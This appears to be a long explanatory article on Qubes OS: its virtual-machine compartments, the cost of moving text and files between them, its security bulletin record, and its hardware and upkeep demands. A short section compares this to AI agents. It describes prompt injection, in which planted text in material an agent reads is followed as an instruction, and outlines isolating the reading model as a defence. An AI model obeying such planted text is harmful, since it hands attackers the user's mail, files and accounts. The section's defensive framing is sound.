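# Qubes OS and compartmentalized desktops: the cost of crossing boundaries, and whether quarantined AI agents repeat it

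## What a compartmentalized desktop is and what it protects

Qubes OS is a free, open-source operating system for desktop and laptop computers. It divides one person's machine into compartments that are isolated from each other so that a break-in in one does not reach the rest. In Qubes OS's *Introduction*, the developers assume that all software contains bugs and that somebody will exploit them, so they aim to "confine, control, and contain the damage". They write with journalists, activists and other likely targets in mind.

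The design comes from Invisible Things Lab, researcher Joanna Rutkowska's security firm. *Qubes OS Architecture* (Rutkowska and Wojtczuk, 2010) described a system that was partly built and partly planned. Release 1 followed on 3 September 2012, according to Qubes OS's *Supported releases*, and the current series, 4.3, dates from 21 December 2025. As of 11 November 2026, the newest release in the Qubes OS news list was 4.3.2, which came out on 2 October.

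Separating activities into compartments gets in the way of ordinary work because people constantly carry things from one activity to another, such as a link from an email into a browser or a bank statement into a tax form. Any movement of data or influence from one compartment into another is a crossing. Crossings take time and attention, and the compartments need memory, updates and setup even when nothing crosses. Whether the separation is worth this burden depends on what it prevents.

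### The ordinary desktop

Rutkowska and Wojtczuk began by arguing that Windows, Mac OS X and Linux could not effectively isolate the programs on one machine from each other. If a malicious website exploits a bug in the browser, the attacker can do whatever the browser can do, which on an ordinary desktop is more or less whatever the person who started it can do. The attacker's code can then open that person's documents, read their mail and copy stored passwords.

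A bug in the kernel, the core of an operating system, is worse because the kernel controls memory, files and devices for every program. On ordinary systems, the kernel also contains the code that runs the Wi-Fi card, so an attacker within Wi-Fi range who exploits a bug in that code gains control of the whole computer. Rutkowska and Wojtczuk blame basic design choices: kernels that hold too much in one piece, an overcomplicated interface between programs and the system, and insecure graphics.

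They wrote this in 2010. Browsers and a number of other programs now run parts of themselves in sandboxes, restricted environments that limit what a hijacked part can touch. But a great deal of desktop software still runs with its user's full rights, and the complaint still applies to it. They were also unimpressed by the usual remedy of patching each bug as it turns up. A patch helps against a known attack but not against a new one aimed at a particular person.

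### How Qubes OS divides the machine

The compartments in Qubes OS are virtual machines. A virtual machine is a computer imitated in software, with its own operating system, disk and share of memory. Programs inside it run as they would on a separate physical computer. A hypervisor is the software that runs several virtual machines on one physical computer and keeps them separate. Qubes OS uses a hypervisor called Xen, which runs directly on the hardware with no ordinary operating system underneath.

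Rutkowska and Wojtczuk argue that a hypervisor can separate virtual machines more securely than Linux separates two programs, because a hypervisor can be much simpler than a normal kernel. A normal kernel offers programs files, networking and many other services, and a bug in any of them may let an attacker through. A hypervisor leaves most of those services out, so its interface to the virtual machines can be simpler too. Modern processors simplify the hypervisor further by doing part of the separation in hardware. Virtual machines were also practical because they run existing Linux and Windows programs, so a small team could build a secure desktop without rewriting a browser or an office suite.

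Each compartment in Qubes OS is a virtual machine that the project calls a qube. Users create separate qubes for different purposes. Rutkowska and Wojtczuk imagined someone with five qubes, one each for random browsing, social accounts, shopping, banking and an employer's work.

Dom0, the privileged administrative domain, draws the desktop, receives keyboard and mouse input, and controls all the other qubes. Anyone who compromises dom0 can do anything the user can do, in every qube. The developers therefore keep it away from the outside world. According to Qubes OS's *Architecture*, dom0 contains no networking code, and the user's applications run outside it.

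Qubes OS uses templates, shared system images that supply programs to many qubes, so that each qube doesn't need a full operating system of its own. This saves disk space and makes updating easier, because the user updates the template once and the qubes based on it get the new versions. Each qube stores only the user's files and settings. If an attacker tampers with the programs inside one qube, those changes disappear when the user restarts it, but anything hidden among the user's files stays. However, a corrupted template would affect every qube based on it.

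A disposable is a qube that the system creates for one task and destroys afterwards. It is useful for opening a strange link or a file from an unknown sender.

Qubes OS also isolates hardware. It assigns the network card to a separate, unprivileged qube, and another qube can hold the USB controllers, which have to handle whatever device someone plugs in. An attacker who exploits the Wi-Fi driver gains the network qube and little else. Rutkowska and Wojtczuk compared this to controlling a hotel's network. The attacker can read or tamper with unencrypted traffic, so the other qubes still have to encrypt what they send.

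All of these qubes display their windows on one desktop, so a hostile program in the browsing qube could draw a perfect copy of the bank's login window. To help the user tell the two apart, Qubes OS lets the user give each qube a colour, and dom0 draws a border in that colour around every window the qube opens. The qube supplies only the contents of the window, so it cannot forge the border. Rutkowska and Wojtczuk hoped that users would hardly need to be aware that their programs ran in different virtual machines, but the borders protect only users who look at them.

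### One attachment on two desktops

Rutkowska and Wojtczuk illustrate the difference with an infected PDF. A colleague sends the file for a shared project, and it contains an exploit, which is data crafted to trigger a bug in the viewer and make it run the attacker's code.

On an ordinary desktop, the user double-clicks the attachment and the viewer opens it with the user's rights, which the attacker's code now has too. It can search the documents folder, take the browser's saved logins, wait until the user visits the bank's website, and mail the same PDF to everyone in the address book. With a second exploit, against the kernel, it controls the whole machine.

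On Qubes OS, the user reads work mail in a virtual machine called the work qube. If a malicious attachment exploits the viewer there, the attacker gains control of that qube, including its mail, its reports and its connection to the employer's network. But banking and private mail are in other qubes, and the attacker's code can't access their files. To reach them, the attacker needs another exploit, against the hypervisor, dom0 or the processor, or needs the user to transfer something infected into one of those qubes.

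Compartmentalization perhaps protected little of the user's work. Rutkowska and Wojtczuk concede that the colleague's machine must already be compromised, so the attacker probably has the project's documents anyway. It did protect the parts of the user's life that have nothing to do with the project. Opening the attachment in a disposable is safer, because the exploit then runs in a machine that holds only that document and disappears when it shuts down. But the user has to decide to do this and move the file across a boundary, even though such files are nearly always harmless.

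Qubes OS did not prevent the break-in in either case. In Qubes OS's *Security design goals*, the developers write that an attacker can compromise a buggy browser in a qube just as easily as on regular Linux. They also don't try to protect programs in the same qube from each other, and by default a program can take administrator rights inside its qube without a password. In January 2026 the Xen Project published an advisory about a flaw that weakened isolation only inside a virtual machine. In Qubes OS's *XSAs released on 2026-01-27* (2026), the developers promised to fix it at some later date, without a security bulletin, because the system does not rely on that isolation.

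The protection depends heavily on how the user divides activities among qubes. Someone who does everything in a single qube has roughly an ordinary Linux desktop, except that a separate qube handles the network card.

### What the isolation still trusts

Containment depends on the software and hardware that keep qubes separate. The 2010 document listed where an attacker inside one qube might look for bugs to exploit next: the hypervisor, two dom0 programs that deal with the other qubes, and the processor. The public record since then gives some idea of where flaws turned up.

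The project publishes signed security bulletins to report flaws that matter to its users. De Gregorio (2026), in *Qubes OS Security in the Public Record*, collected all 109 bulletins from May 2011 to August 2025 and used keywords in their titles to sort them by the component at fault. He then checked 30 of the results by hand against the full texts and disagreed with the main label in one case. Of the 109, 87 (79.8%) trace to Xen, processors or other upstream components, which the Qubes developers take from somebody else. The remaining 22 concern Qubes OS's own code.

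That split fits the design, which keeps the project's own privileged code small. The code that displays other qubes' windows on the desktop adds only about 2,500 lines to dom0, according to documentation De Gregorio cites. But as he points out, a small share of the bulletins does not prove that this code is safe. The split also means that the security of a Qubes OS laptop depends mostly on how well the Xen developers, Intel and AMD do their work, and users have no say in that.

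De Gregorio's second figure comes from the Xen Project's advisories about its hypervisor. The project had published 464 by late January 2026, and 113 of them affected Qubes OS. Some of the others concern Xen features that Qubes OS does not use. Others describe flaws that only let an attacker crash or freeze the machine, and Qubes OS's *Xen security advisory (XSA) tracker* excludes those from the count by policy.

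The proportion was much lower in March 2017, when Qubes OS's *Xen Security Advisory (XSA) Tracker* (2017) listed 17 of 203 advisories, or 8.37%, as affecting the system. If the project has counted the same way throughout, 96 of the 261 advisories since then have affected it, more than a third. Processor flaws probably explain part of the rise. In 2018 researchers began to disclose a long series of flaws in how processors run instructions before knowing whether they are needed, which can leave traces of one program's data where another can read them. De Gregorio found 23 bulletins about such flaws or related processor updates, all from 2018 or later.

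He describes the yearly number of bulletins after 2018 as flat, but his data stop in August 2025, and bulletins have been more frequent in 2026. In its periodic signed statements, the security team gave the total as 109 on 12 March (Qubes OS's *Qubes Canary 046* (2026)) and 118 on 9 September (Qubes OS's *Qubes Canary 048* (2026)). Bulletin 123 followed on 10 November. That is 14 in eight months, compared with nine or ten a year from 2018 to 2025, though one year is weak evidence for a trend.

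Judging by their titles, three of the latest eight bulletins concern the project's own tools. One of the flaws in these tools, apparently the subject of bulletin 118, was serious. *CVE-2026-82636* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, records that a user who copied a file from dom0 to a hostile qube could trigger an error message that dom0 then executed as a command. The flaw was in the code for copying files across the boundary between the two, and it exposed dom0, the most protected part of the system.

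The isolation between qubes depends on processor makers. On computers with AMD's Zen 5 processors, a malicious qube may be able to read other qubes' data, according to Bulletin 123, reprinted in full on the free-software blog aggregator Planet Debian (2026). AMD had earlier said that Zen 5 was free of two of the flaws involved, then corrected itself.

De Gregorio counted published advisories, so none of these figures measures break-ins. The number of advisories depends on how many researchers are looking for flaws, what the projects choose to disclose and how many flaws they bundle into one notice. A year with many bulletins may be one in which researchers looked more closely, and a year with few would not show that nobody broke in. The project nearly always publishes a patch with the bulletin, so an updated machine is unlikely to be open to the listed flaws. The advisories do show which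 parts an attacker would have to defeat.

### The same problem in AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, for instance to read mail, run programs or send messages. Its next step depends partly on what it has just read. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in the material an agent reads so that the agent will follow it as an instruction.

An AI agent with access to its user's mail, files and accounts has much the same weakness as an ordinary desktop, because one malicious message can give an attacker access to everything the agent can reach. The attacker doesn't need a software bug like the one the infected PDF exploited, since the model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text. Some designers have therefore taken the same approach as Rutkowska and Wojtczuk. They assume that an attacker will sometimes take control of the part that reads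 untrusted text, so they isolate it. One model reads the text and has no tools, while another plans the work and never sees the text.

Information still has to pass between the two models for the agent to use what it reads. Each transfer is a crossing, like moving a file out of a qube. On Qubes OS, users make many of these crossings by hand, and the system still has few users. An agent might make its crossings in software without interrupting its user, or it might stop and ask each time. Whether the experience of Qubes OS is a warning for such agents depends on whether they have to ask, and how often.

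## Moving text and files between compartments

Moving text or a file from one qube to another on Qubes OS is a crossing. Its crossing cost is the actions, time, attention or computation it takes, plus the work of repeating it when it goes wrong. The Qubes OS project says secure copying and file transfer help make it "easy and convenient" to run many qubes. Brockmeier (2024), reviewing release 4.2 for the Linux news site LWN in *A modest update to Qubes OS*, called the experience "sometimes cumbersome". Both descriptions are vague, and the steps themselves show the burden more clearly.

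### Copying text

Each qube has its own clipboard. Text passes between qubes through a separate global clipboard in dom0, and Qubes OS's *How to copy and paste text* gives the procedure:

1. Select the text in the source window and press Ctrl+C. This puts it on the source qube's own clipboard.
2. With the same window in focus, press Ctrl+Shift+C. This copies the text to the global clipboard, and a notification shows how many bytes it contains.
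3. Select the target window and press Ctrl+Shift+V. This moves the text to the target qube's clipboard and empties the global one.
4. Press Ctrl+V to paste.

Copying text between compartments takes six actions, compared with four for an ordinary copy, counting the selection and the change of window in both cases. The developers say it becomes fast with practice. It works only for plain text, so users have to transfer pictures and formatted paragraphs as files.

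If all qubes shared one clipboard, a password copied from the vault, an offline qube for secrets, would immediately be available to every running qube, including the untrusted one that handles the network. Ctrl+Shift+V prevents this by giving the text only to the qube whose window has focus. Ctrl+Shift+C keeps a hostile qube from slipping a command into whatever the user is about to paste elsewhere. The qube can fill its own clipboard with anything, but the text stays there until the user fetches it with that shortcut. Dom0 intercepts both key combinations before any qube receives them, and according to Qubes OS's *GUI virtualization*, no qube can trigger the transfer itself.

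A hostile qube may still steal a paste. A newly opened window takes the focus by default, so a qube that opens one just before the user presses Ctrl+Shift+V will receive the text. Users can change this setting, but the Qubes OS project has not confirmed that doing so stops the attack in every case.

The two extra key combinations are there mainly for compatibility, not security. Rutkowska and Wojtczuk's 2010 design had only Ctrl+Shift+C and Ctrl+Shift+V. The system would copy whatever the user had marked and then paste it into the target program, which would have taken no more actions than an ordinary copy. Ouellet (2017) asked on the developers' mailing list, in *Distinct inter/intra vm clipboard shortcuts*, why the finished system needed four combinations. Marek Marczykowski-Górecki of Invisible Things Lab answered that compatibility was the main reason, and perhaps the only one, because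 programs have no universal command for copy or paste, and in a terminal Ctrl+C usually means something else. He also agreed that timing was a problem, since dom0 might fetch the clipboard before the program had put the new text on it. One user on the list had bound the two copying steps to a single mouse button.

The extra steps also give people more chances to make a mistake. Windl (2020), in *the qubes clipboard*, described marking text in a terminal, pressing Ctrl+Shift+C, getting a confirmation and then pasting the wrong text into another qube. The terminal used the same shortcut for copying, but dom0 had intercepted it, so the marked text probably never reached the qube's clipboard. SecureDrop, which sources use to send documents to journalists, has a workstation that runs on Qubes OS with the inter-qube clipboard disabled by default. SecureDrop's *Managing clipboard access* warns that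 the four steps can be hard to follow and that a user could easily paste a password into a message to a source. Administrators can re-enable copying for chosen qubes, in one direction or both.

The procedure does not make the text itself safe. What looks like a link could be a long string of junk that exploits a bug in the receiving word processor. The Qubes OS project therefore advises users to copy only from more trusted qubes to less trusted ones. This advice is hard to follow in an office, where much of the work involves putting material from outside into one's own documents.

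### Files, attachments and devices

Copying a file between qubes adds more work than copying text, because on an ordinary desktop the user often wouldn't have to copy the file at all. The mail program saves an attachment, and the spreadsheet program can open it. According to the Qubes OS guide *How to copy and move files*, the user right-clicks the file, chooses the copy command and names the target qube in a dialog that dom0 displays. The system starts the target if it isn't running. The file arrives in a folder named after the source qube, and the user can then move it where it belongs.

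No third qube can read the file during the transfer, and the source qube can't overwrite arbitrary files in the target. The data travels through shared memory, so the receiving qube doesn't have to interpret a disk's partitions or file system, as a computer must with a USB stick. The Qubes OS project claims that this makes the transfer safer than carrying files between two physically separate machines. But as with text, the file's contents may still be malicious.

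Opening a suspicious file in a disposable takes less work. According to Qubes OS's *How to use disposables*, the user right-clicks the file, chooses to view or edit it in a disposable, and waits "a few seconds" for the program to appear, with no dialog to answer. If the user edits and saves the file, the new version crosses back and overwrites the original in the first qube. A hijacked program in the disposable could presumably return a malicious file the same way. The command-line version has a view-only option.

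The wait for a disposable to start varies a great deal. Release 4.3 introduced preloaded disposables, which the system starts before the user needs them. In *Preloaded dispoables in 4.3* (2025), a thread on the project's forum, a volunteer moderator called deeplow reported start times under five seconds but hadn't measured them carefully. Another tester in the thread ran a timing script ten times on a moderately busy machine. Ordinary disposables took about 21 seconds on average and preloaded ones about 28, assuming the script counted seconds. Sometimes neither the new disposable nor the preloaded one started. These figures come from two people's computers, so they give little more than a range.

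Users who want to keep an untrusted PDF can convert it. A disposable opens the file and turns it into plain bitmap images, and the original qube builds a new PDF from them. Any exploit in the original file should not carry over to the new one, because the disposable sends back only the images. Users can then open the new PDF in the original qube or send it to someone who doesn't use Qubes OS. According to Qubes OS, the new file is somewhat larger, and users can't search its text without first running character recognition.

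USB devices need a similar decision. On most computers, a memory stick appears in the file manager when someone plugs it in. On Qubes OS with a USB qube, the stick goes to that qube first, and the user has to pass it on. In the Qubes OS project's *How to use USB devices*, the user clicks a tray icon, hovers over the device and clicks the qube that should have it, then goes through the menu again to detach it. According to the project, a single stick typically shows up as several entries because the menu offers the whole drive, each partition and the USB device itself. For security reasons, the project warns against passing through the USB device when attaching only the storage would do.

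### How a policy decides

File copies and disposables both use qrexec, which carries requests between qubes. A program in one qube calls a named service, such as the one for copying files, and gives a destination. Dom0 checks the policy for that service. If the policy permits the call, qrexec starts the matching program in the destination qube and connects the two programs so they can exchange data.

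The project ships a set of rules with the system, and Qubes OS's *Default qrexec policy* has this one for copying files:

```
qubes.Filecopy    *    @anyvm    @anyvm    ask
```

The first column names the service. The asterisk means the rule applies whatever argument the caller adds. The next two columns give the source and the destination, and `@anyvm` stands for any qube except dom0. Under this rule, Qubes asks the user whenever one qube tries to copy a file to another.

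"Ask" produces the dialog. The other two actions, "allow" and "deny", don't involve the user. By default, a qube may open a file in a new disposable without the dialog.

Users can write their own rules, which dom0 reads before the defaults, stopping at the first rule that matches. One example in Qubes OS's *How to edit a policy* forbids pasting from the untrusted qube into the vault. Another, in Qubes OS's *RPC policies*, lets qubes with the tag "work" exchange files freely but blocks copies between them and all other qubes. The user decides once and doesn't see the dialog again for those qubes, but still has to copy each file, so a rule removes only part of the effort of crossing. Until recently, these settings were hard to find. Brockmeier credits release 4.2 with collecting the controls for the clipboard, files, links and USB devices in one program.

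### Split GPG: software makes the crossing

GPG is a program that encrypts and signs messages and files. Signing requires a private key, and anyone who steals it can sign as its owner. Split GPG keeps the key in one qube, preferably offline, while the mail program runs in another.

With Split GPG, when the user sends a signed email, the mail program calls a substitute for GPG. The substitute passes the request through qrexec to the key's qube, where the real GPG signs the message and returns the signature, so the key never leaves its qube. Without Split GPG, a user with an offline key would have to copy each message to the key's qube, sign it there and copy the result back. Split GPG automates both transfers, so the user at most has to answer a prompt.

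How often the approval prompt appears depends on the settings. In Qubes OS's *Split GPG*, one approval lasts five minutes by default, and a notification appears each time something uses the key. The documentation's example of changing the approval period sets it to 86,400 seconds, or one day. The default for the newer version is unclear because Qubes OS's *Split GPG-2* lists it as confirmation of every request in one place and five minutes in another.

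A longer approval period means fewer interruptions, but each approval covers more requests that the user hasn't considered. An attacker who controls the mail qube can't take the key, but during those five minutes they could use it to sign or decrypt things, and only the notifications would reveal it. Asking every time would not fully solve this, because the user can't see what the key is about to sign. In Split GPG-2, the key's qube doesn't have the data either, since it receives only a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the data.

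### Gestures and dialogs

With the clipboard, the user starts the crossing by pressing a key combination in one window and then a second one in another window. These key presses both move the text and authorize the move. With Split GPG, a program starts the crossing and a yes-or-no dialog interrupts the user, much as an AI agent does when it stops for approval.

The clipboard gesture gives more information about what the user wants than a yes or no to a dialog does. With eight qubes running, the user picks one of 8 × 7 = 56 possible pairs of source and target. If all the pairs were equally likely, this choice would carry log₂ 56, or about 5.8 bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. A yes or no carries at most one bit, and averages about 0.08 if the user says yes 99 times out of 100. People mostly copy between a few favourite pairs, so the real difference is smaller. The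 gesture also shows that the user wanted a transfer at that moment, while a yes to a dialog shows only that they didn't object to one.

The user's gesture doesn't guarantee that the right text reaches the right window. The source qube supplies the text when dom0 requests it, so a hijacked qube could probably substitute other text, and the notification would show only the number of bytes. The user can also send the text to the wrong window by mistake.

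Copying a file falls between the two. A hijacked qube can call the service and make the dialog appear without any click from the user, but the user still has to choose where the file goes. According to Qubes OS's *qrexec.policy*, dom0 suggests no target unless the policy sets one, even if the calling qube has named one. Qubes OS's *Copying files* explains that command-line users had to type the destination qube's name twice until release 4.0 added new commands.

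A policy can fill in the target in advance, so the user only has to confirm. The Qubes OS developers warn that this may reduce security if the user doesn't read the prompts carefully. This is their judgement rather than an experimental result, but it seems plausible. They don't rely on the user's answer for the service that lets one qube run commands in another. With "ask", the dialog could not reliably show which command would run, because a hijacked qube could substitute a different one. The Qubes OS policy therefore denies these calls, except when a qube runs commands in a disposable created for that call.

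Dialogs can, however, reveal requests that the user didn't make. If a Split GPG dialog for decrypting something appears while the user is away from their mail, something is probably wrong, and the developers count this warning among Split GPG's benefits. The warning works only if the user still reads the dialogs, which is more likely when there are few of them.

### An hour of office work

The total burden of compartments over some period is

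**burden = standing cost + Σ (number of crossings of each kind × cost of each)**

Memory, updates and setup make up the standing cost, and the sum covers everything else.

Suppose a bookkeeper spends an hour on invoices. She keeps her mail in one qube, her accounts in another and her passwords in the vault. She copies invoice numbers, addresses and passwords between them, opens attachments in disposables and saves a few files to the accounts qube. She also converts one PDF, reads a client's memory stick and signs two emails. The numbers of crossings below are invented. The times are the extra seconds each crossing takes compared with an ordinary desktop. They are also assumptions, except the time for disposables, which comes from the slower measurement on the forum.

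| Kind of crossing | Number | Extra seconds each | Total seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying text | 12 | 4 | 48 |
| Opening a file in a disposable | 5 | 21 | 105 |
| Copying a file | 3 | 12 | 36 |
| Converting a PDF | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| Attaching and detaching a USB stick | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| Approving a signature | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| **All crossings** | **24** | | **225** |

The crossings take 3 minutes 45 seconds, about 6% of the hour. The five disposables she opens account for nearly half of that. If each started in five seconds, they would take 25 seconds instead of 105, the total would fall to 145 seconds, and copying text would take the most time. On these assumptions, disposables take the most time whenever each needs more than 9.6 seconds to start.

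Waiting time differs slightly from working time, because she can read another email while a disposable starts but has to concentrate while copying a password. Mistakes also add to the time spent copying text. If one copy in ten went wrong and took 20 seconds to notice and repeat, each copy would take 4 + 0.1 × 20 = 6 seconds on average, and the twelve would take 72 seconds.

Preloading could make the largest item much smaller, at least on a machine where it works as intended. But a preloaded disposable uses memory the whole time it waits, even if she never opens an attachment.

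## Hardware demands and upkeep

Compartments burden the user even when nothing crosses between them. On Qubes OS, running qubes take up memory, graphics are slower, installing and updating software takes work, and a computer that runs the system properly can be hard to find. This burden is the same whether the user copies one file a week or fifty a day.

### Processor, memory and disk

Qubes OS's *System requirements* gives a minimum and a recommended level:

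| | Minimum | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | 64-bit Intel or AMD | 64-bit Intel |
| Memory | 6 GB | 16 GB |
| Disk space | 32 GB | 128 GB, preferably on a fast solid-state drive |
| Graphics | Not specified | Intel integrated graphics |

The minimum for memory was 4 GB when Qubes OS (2016) announced the requirements for the 4.x releases.

The processor also needs certain virtualization features. Intel's VT-x (AMD-V on AMD) lets a qube's operating system run directly on the processor while Xen stays in control. Intel's EPT (RVI on AMD) separates the qubes' memory. Each qube's operating system keeps its own map of where its data is, and the processor checks every access against a second map that belongs to Xen. Before release 4.0, Qubes OS left more of this work to software, and a serious bug in Xen's code for it affected the system. In *Certified hardware*, the Qubes OS developers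 say they hope that doing this work in hardware will prevent similar bugs.

VT-d (AMD-Vi on AMD processors) limits which parts of memory a device can reach. A network card reads and writes memory without going through the processor, so without this limit an attacker in the network qube could use the card to overwrite dom0. The 2016 announcement made this feature mandatory, and the Qubes OS system requirements still list it.

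The project advises against AMD processors because of how AMD distributes microcode, the low-level code inside a processor. Some processor flaws need a microcode update, which the Qubes developers can usually send to Intel machines with their other security updates. Users of AMD laptops and desktops typically have to wait for AMD to pass the fix to the computer's manufacturer and for the manufacturer to release new firmware, which many never do.

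### A memory budget for a 16 GB laptop

Qubes OS moves memory between running qubes as their needs change. According to Qubes OS's *Qubes memory manager (qmemman)*, each participating qube reports its memory use to a program in dom0. The program takes 130% of that figure, excluding disk cache, as the amount the qube needs to run efficiently, then divides all available memory in proportion to these needs.

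Suppose three qubes use 2, 1 and 0.5 GB, and the computer has 9.1 GB to divide among them. The memory manager counts each qube's need as 1.3 times its use, so they need 2.6, 1.3 and 0.65 GB, or 4.55 GB in total. That is half of what is available, so each qube gets twice its need, or 5.2, 2.6 and 1.3 GB. If the user then opens a large spreadsheet in the second qube and its use rises to 4 GB, its need rises to 5.2 GB, and the memory manager changes the shares to 2.8, 5.6 and 0.7 GB.

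The manager never shrinks a qube below its need. When the user starts another qube, the manager looks for spare memory in the running qubes, and the request fails if it can't find enough. The 130% rule therefore limits how many qubes can run at once on a machine.

Dom0 and the qubes that handle hardware come first in the budget. A user's report gives a rough figure for dom0: in Zander (2018), in *memory management in dom0*, it was using 1.3 GB, which makes its need about 1.7 GB. If the network, firewall and USB qubes take 0.4 GB each, which is an assumption, the total is 2.9 GB. A 16 GB laptop then has 13.1 GB left for applications. The next table shows how many application qubes fit, with assumed figures for what each one uses:

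| Memory in use per application qube | Qubes on 6 GB | Qubes on 16 GB | Qubes on 32 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 GB (mail or documents) | 2 | 12 | 27 |
| 1.5 GB (a browser with some tabs) | 1 | 6 | 14 |
| 3 GB (a browser with many tabs) | 0 | 3 | 7 |

These are upper limits, since firmware and integrated graphics also reserve some memory. Xen's own records use little, and the Qubes OS source code allows about 7 MB of them for a qube with two virtual processors. Nearly all the memory goes to each qube's programs and its separate operating system.

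In the 2020 Qubes OS user survey, about 38% of respondents typically ran three to five qubes at once, and about the same share ran six to ten. If each qube uses 1.5 GB, the recommended 16 GB of memory is enough for the first group, but only for those in the second who run six. However, respondents may have counted the network, firewall and USB qubes. If they did, they ran only three to seven qubes for applications, and 16 GB would be too little only for those who ran ten in total. A 6 GB machine may start Qubes OS, but it has too little memory to run many separate qubes.

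Memory does not always go where the user wants it. Zander's browser was running out of memory while dom0 had 4 GB and used a third of it. The browser's qube may have reached the memory limit in its settings.

The Qubes OS 4.3 release notes list a leaner configuration for the network and USB qubes, which frees some memory. But the release also adds preloaded disposables, which use memory continuously so that users don't have to wait for a disposable when they cross a boundary.

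### Drawing without the graphics processor

Most computers have a graphics processor, or GPU, that draws 3D scenes and helps play video. On Qubes OS, dom0 can use the GPU for desktop effects, but programs in ordinary qubes normally use the main processor to draw. An earlier version of the Qubes OS FAQ called this "mostly a security decision", because sharing the GPU would make the code that displays other qubes' windows much more complex.

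Giving a qube direct control of the only GPU would undermine the separation between qubes. Dom0 uses that GPU to draw every window and coloured border, so a hijacked qube that controlled it could presumably watch the whole screen or forge a border. If several qubes share the GPU instead, privileged software has to accept drawing commands from all of them, and a bug in that software could let an attacker escape from a qube.

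*Hostile Multi-Tenancy on Commodity GPUs*, a set of slides by Obenour from Invisible Things Lab, argues that no existing way to share a GPU meets the needs of Qubes OS. Some expose a lot of code to attack. Others serve only one virtual machine at a time, need expensive hardware or are proprietary. The Xen Project describes Xen's support for GPU acceleration as poor and says that XenServer, a Xen product, offers it only for virtual machines that the operator trusts.

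The limitation is mostly a nuisance for video. According to an older Qubes OS FAQ, YouTube works in a qube, though the main processor does more of the work. This probably drains a laptop's battery faster. Video calls are harder because the processor must compress the user's own video while decoding everyone else's. The user must also connect the camera and microphone to the right qube. In the 2020 survey, 36% of respondents said they used cameras and 60% said they used microphones.

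3D games perform worst. In *Games on Qubes + Whonix*, Šesták (2017) described running Smokin' Guns, already an old game, on a four-core laptop processor. The game kept all four cores about 80% busy and still lagged at times. On the same hardware, a Windows 7 qube could not even display the game's menu smoothly. Newer processors would do better, though newer games also need more processing power.

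The project has since softened its FAQ answer on games and video editors from "Those won't fly" to "possible, but not recommended". One way to run them is to install a second graphics card and assign it to a single qube. *Seamless GPU passthrough on Qubes OS with VirtualGL*, a guide from the project's forum, warns that the mouse can't turn the camera in some games, so players will probably want a gamepad. Another way is to use SR-IOV, a hardware feature that makes one device appear as several. Spike (2026) explains how to set this up on Intel graphics in *Virtualised Intel GPU with SR-IOV*, but users have to run a third-party driver in dom0 with kernel privileges, so a flaw in the driver could expose every qube.

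The 4.3 release notes list no GPU acceleration for ordinary qubes. Obenour has told other developers that another approach, DRM native contexts, should work on any graphics hardware that Linux supports.

### Installing and updating programs

On an ordinary Fedora computer, one command installs the image editor GIMP:

```
sudo dnf install gimp
```

A Qubes OS user can run this command in a qube, but GIMP will disappear when the qube restarts, because the qube takes its programs from a template. To keep GIMP, the user has to install it in the template:

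1. Find out which template the qube uses and open a terminal there.
2. Run the installation command.
3. Shut down the template.
4. Save any open work in the qube and restart it.
5. Open the qube's settings and add GIMP to its menu.

Qubes OS's *Frequently asked questions (FAQ)* presents this separation of installing software from using it as an advantage, since a hijacked qube can't alter the shared programs. But every qube based on that template now has GIMP, along with any malicious code that came with it. A user who doesn't trust a program can install it in a copy of the template, but then has another template to maintain.

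Someone who keeps all the default templates has to update dom0, Fedora, Debian and two Whonix systems, which send their traffic through the Tor anonymity network. Qubes OS has a graphical program that can update them together, but it still has to download and install packages for each system. A running qube keeps using the old programs until the user restarts it, so a browser left open may stay vulnerable for days after the update.

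The templates also need larger upgrades when their distributions stop supporting a version. Release 4.3 came with Fedora 42 in December 2025. By 1 December 2026, SecureDrop was moving its workstation to Fedora 44 because support for Fedora 43 was about to end. Qubes OS itself also needs upgrades. The project promised only six more months of support for release 4.2 once 4.3 was out (Qubes OS, 2025). The upgrade tool selects the templates that need changes, but it shuts them down while it works.

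Software can do much of this upkeep for the user. SecureDrop's workstation installs the new Fedora template during its regular update check, and journalists only have to wait a little longer than usual. SecureDrop can automate this because its developers know which qubes and programs each workstation contains. A private user who has built ten qubes and four customized templates has to personally check that everything still works after an upgrade.

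### Finding a computer that works

A computer can meet every published requirement and still fail to run Qubes OS. In the 2020 survey, many people gave hardware compatibility as a reason for not using the system or for giving it up.

Certified computers are the safest choice. Vendors must offer them with Qubes OS preinstalled, and the project's developers test each update within a major release on them. Vendors must also send the project two units of each configuration, keep selling that configuration for at least a year and pay a monthly fee. The computers must use open-source boot firmware, with exceptions for some of the processor maker's code. These requirements leave only eleven models from five brands, which the project lists without prices. Three of them are refurbished ThinkPads from around 2012, whose processors probably no longer receive the microcode updates that the project recommends.

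Certified computers can still have problems. For the newest model on the list, Qubes OS's *NovaCustom V54 Series Qubes-certified* (2025) notes that people who install the system themselves must choose a non-default kernel. Wi-Fi works only if the network qube uses a Fedora template, and a bug limits one USB-C port to USB 2.0 speed.

For other computers, buyers can check the hardware compatibility list, where users report their own test results. The project neither recommends nor advises against the machines on it. Forum members also keep a shorter list of recommended computers. In August 2021, a member removed the ThinkPad T450s from that list because the laptop could not hold enough memory, then restored it two days later. Buyers can also install Qubes OS on a USB stick and start it on different computers in a shop, if the shop allows it.

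### What cheaper hardware would change

Cheaper memory would let users run more qubes and preload disposables. Notebookcheck (2026) quoted $439.99 for a 32 GB set of DDR5 memory, or $13.75 per gigabyte. At that price, a browser qube that uses 1.5 GB but needs 1.95 GB takes up about $27 worth of memory, and another 16 GB costs $220. This is one shop's price for desktop memory, so it is a poor guide to the cost of a suitable laptop. Many laptops also have soldered memory, so their owners can't add more later.

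Large, fast disks would make extra templates easier to store, and faster processors could handle video in software well enough for most calls. A cheap second graphics card would help with games, but only in the qube that controls it. Sharing one GPU safely among all qubes requires better software.

Even if hardware prices fell, installing GIMP would still take five steps and users would still need to restart qubes after an update. Manufacturers would not be any more likely to release firmware fixes or test their laptops with Xen. More memory may even add to the upkeep, because a user with room for more qubes is more likely to create extra templates for them, and each template needs its own updates.

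## Deciding which activity belongs in which compartment

Even with enough memory for twenty qubes, a user has to decide what goes in each one and keep to that decision every day. This work is separate from crossing boundaries between qubes and from meeting the hardware demands. In an interview for Tom's Hardware's *Qubes OS*, before the first release, Rutkowska said that using the system should be about as easy as using Windows, but that "the catch" was deciding how to divide somebody's digital life.

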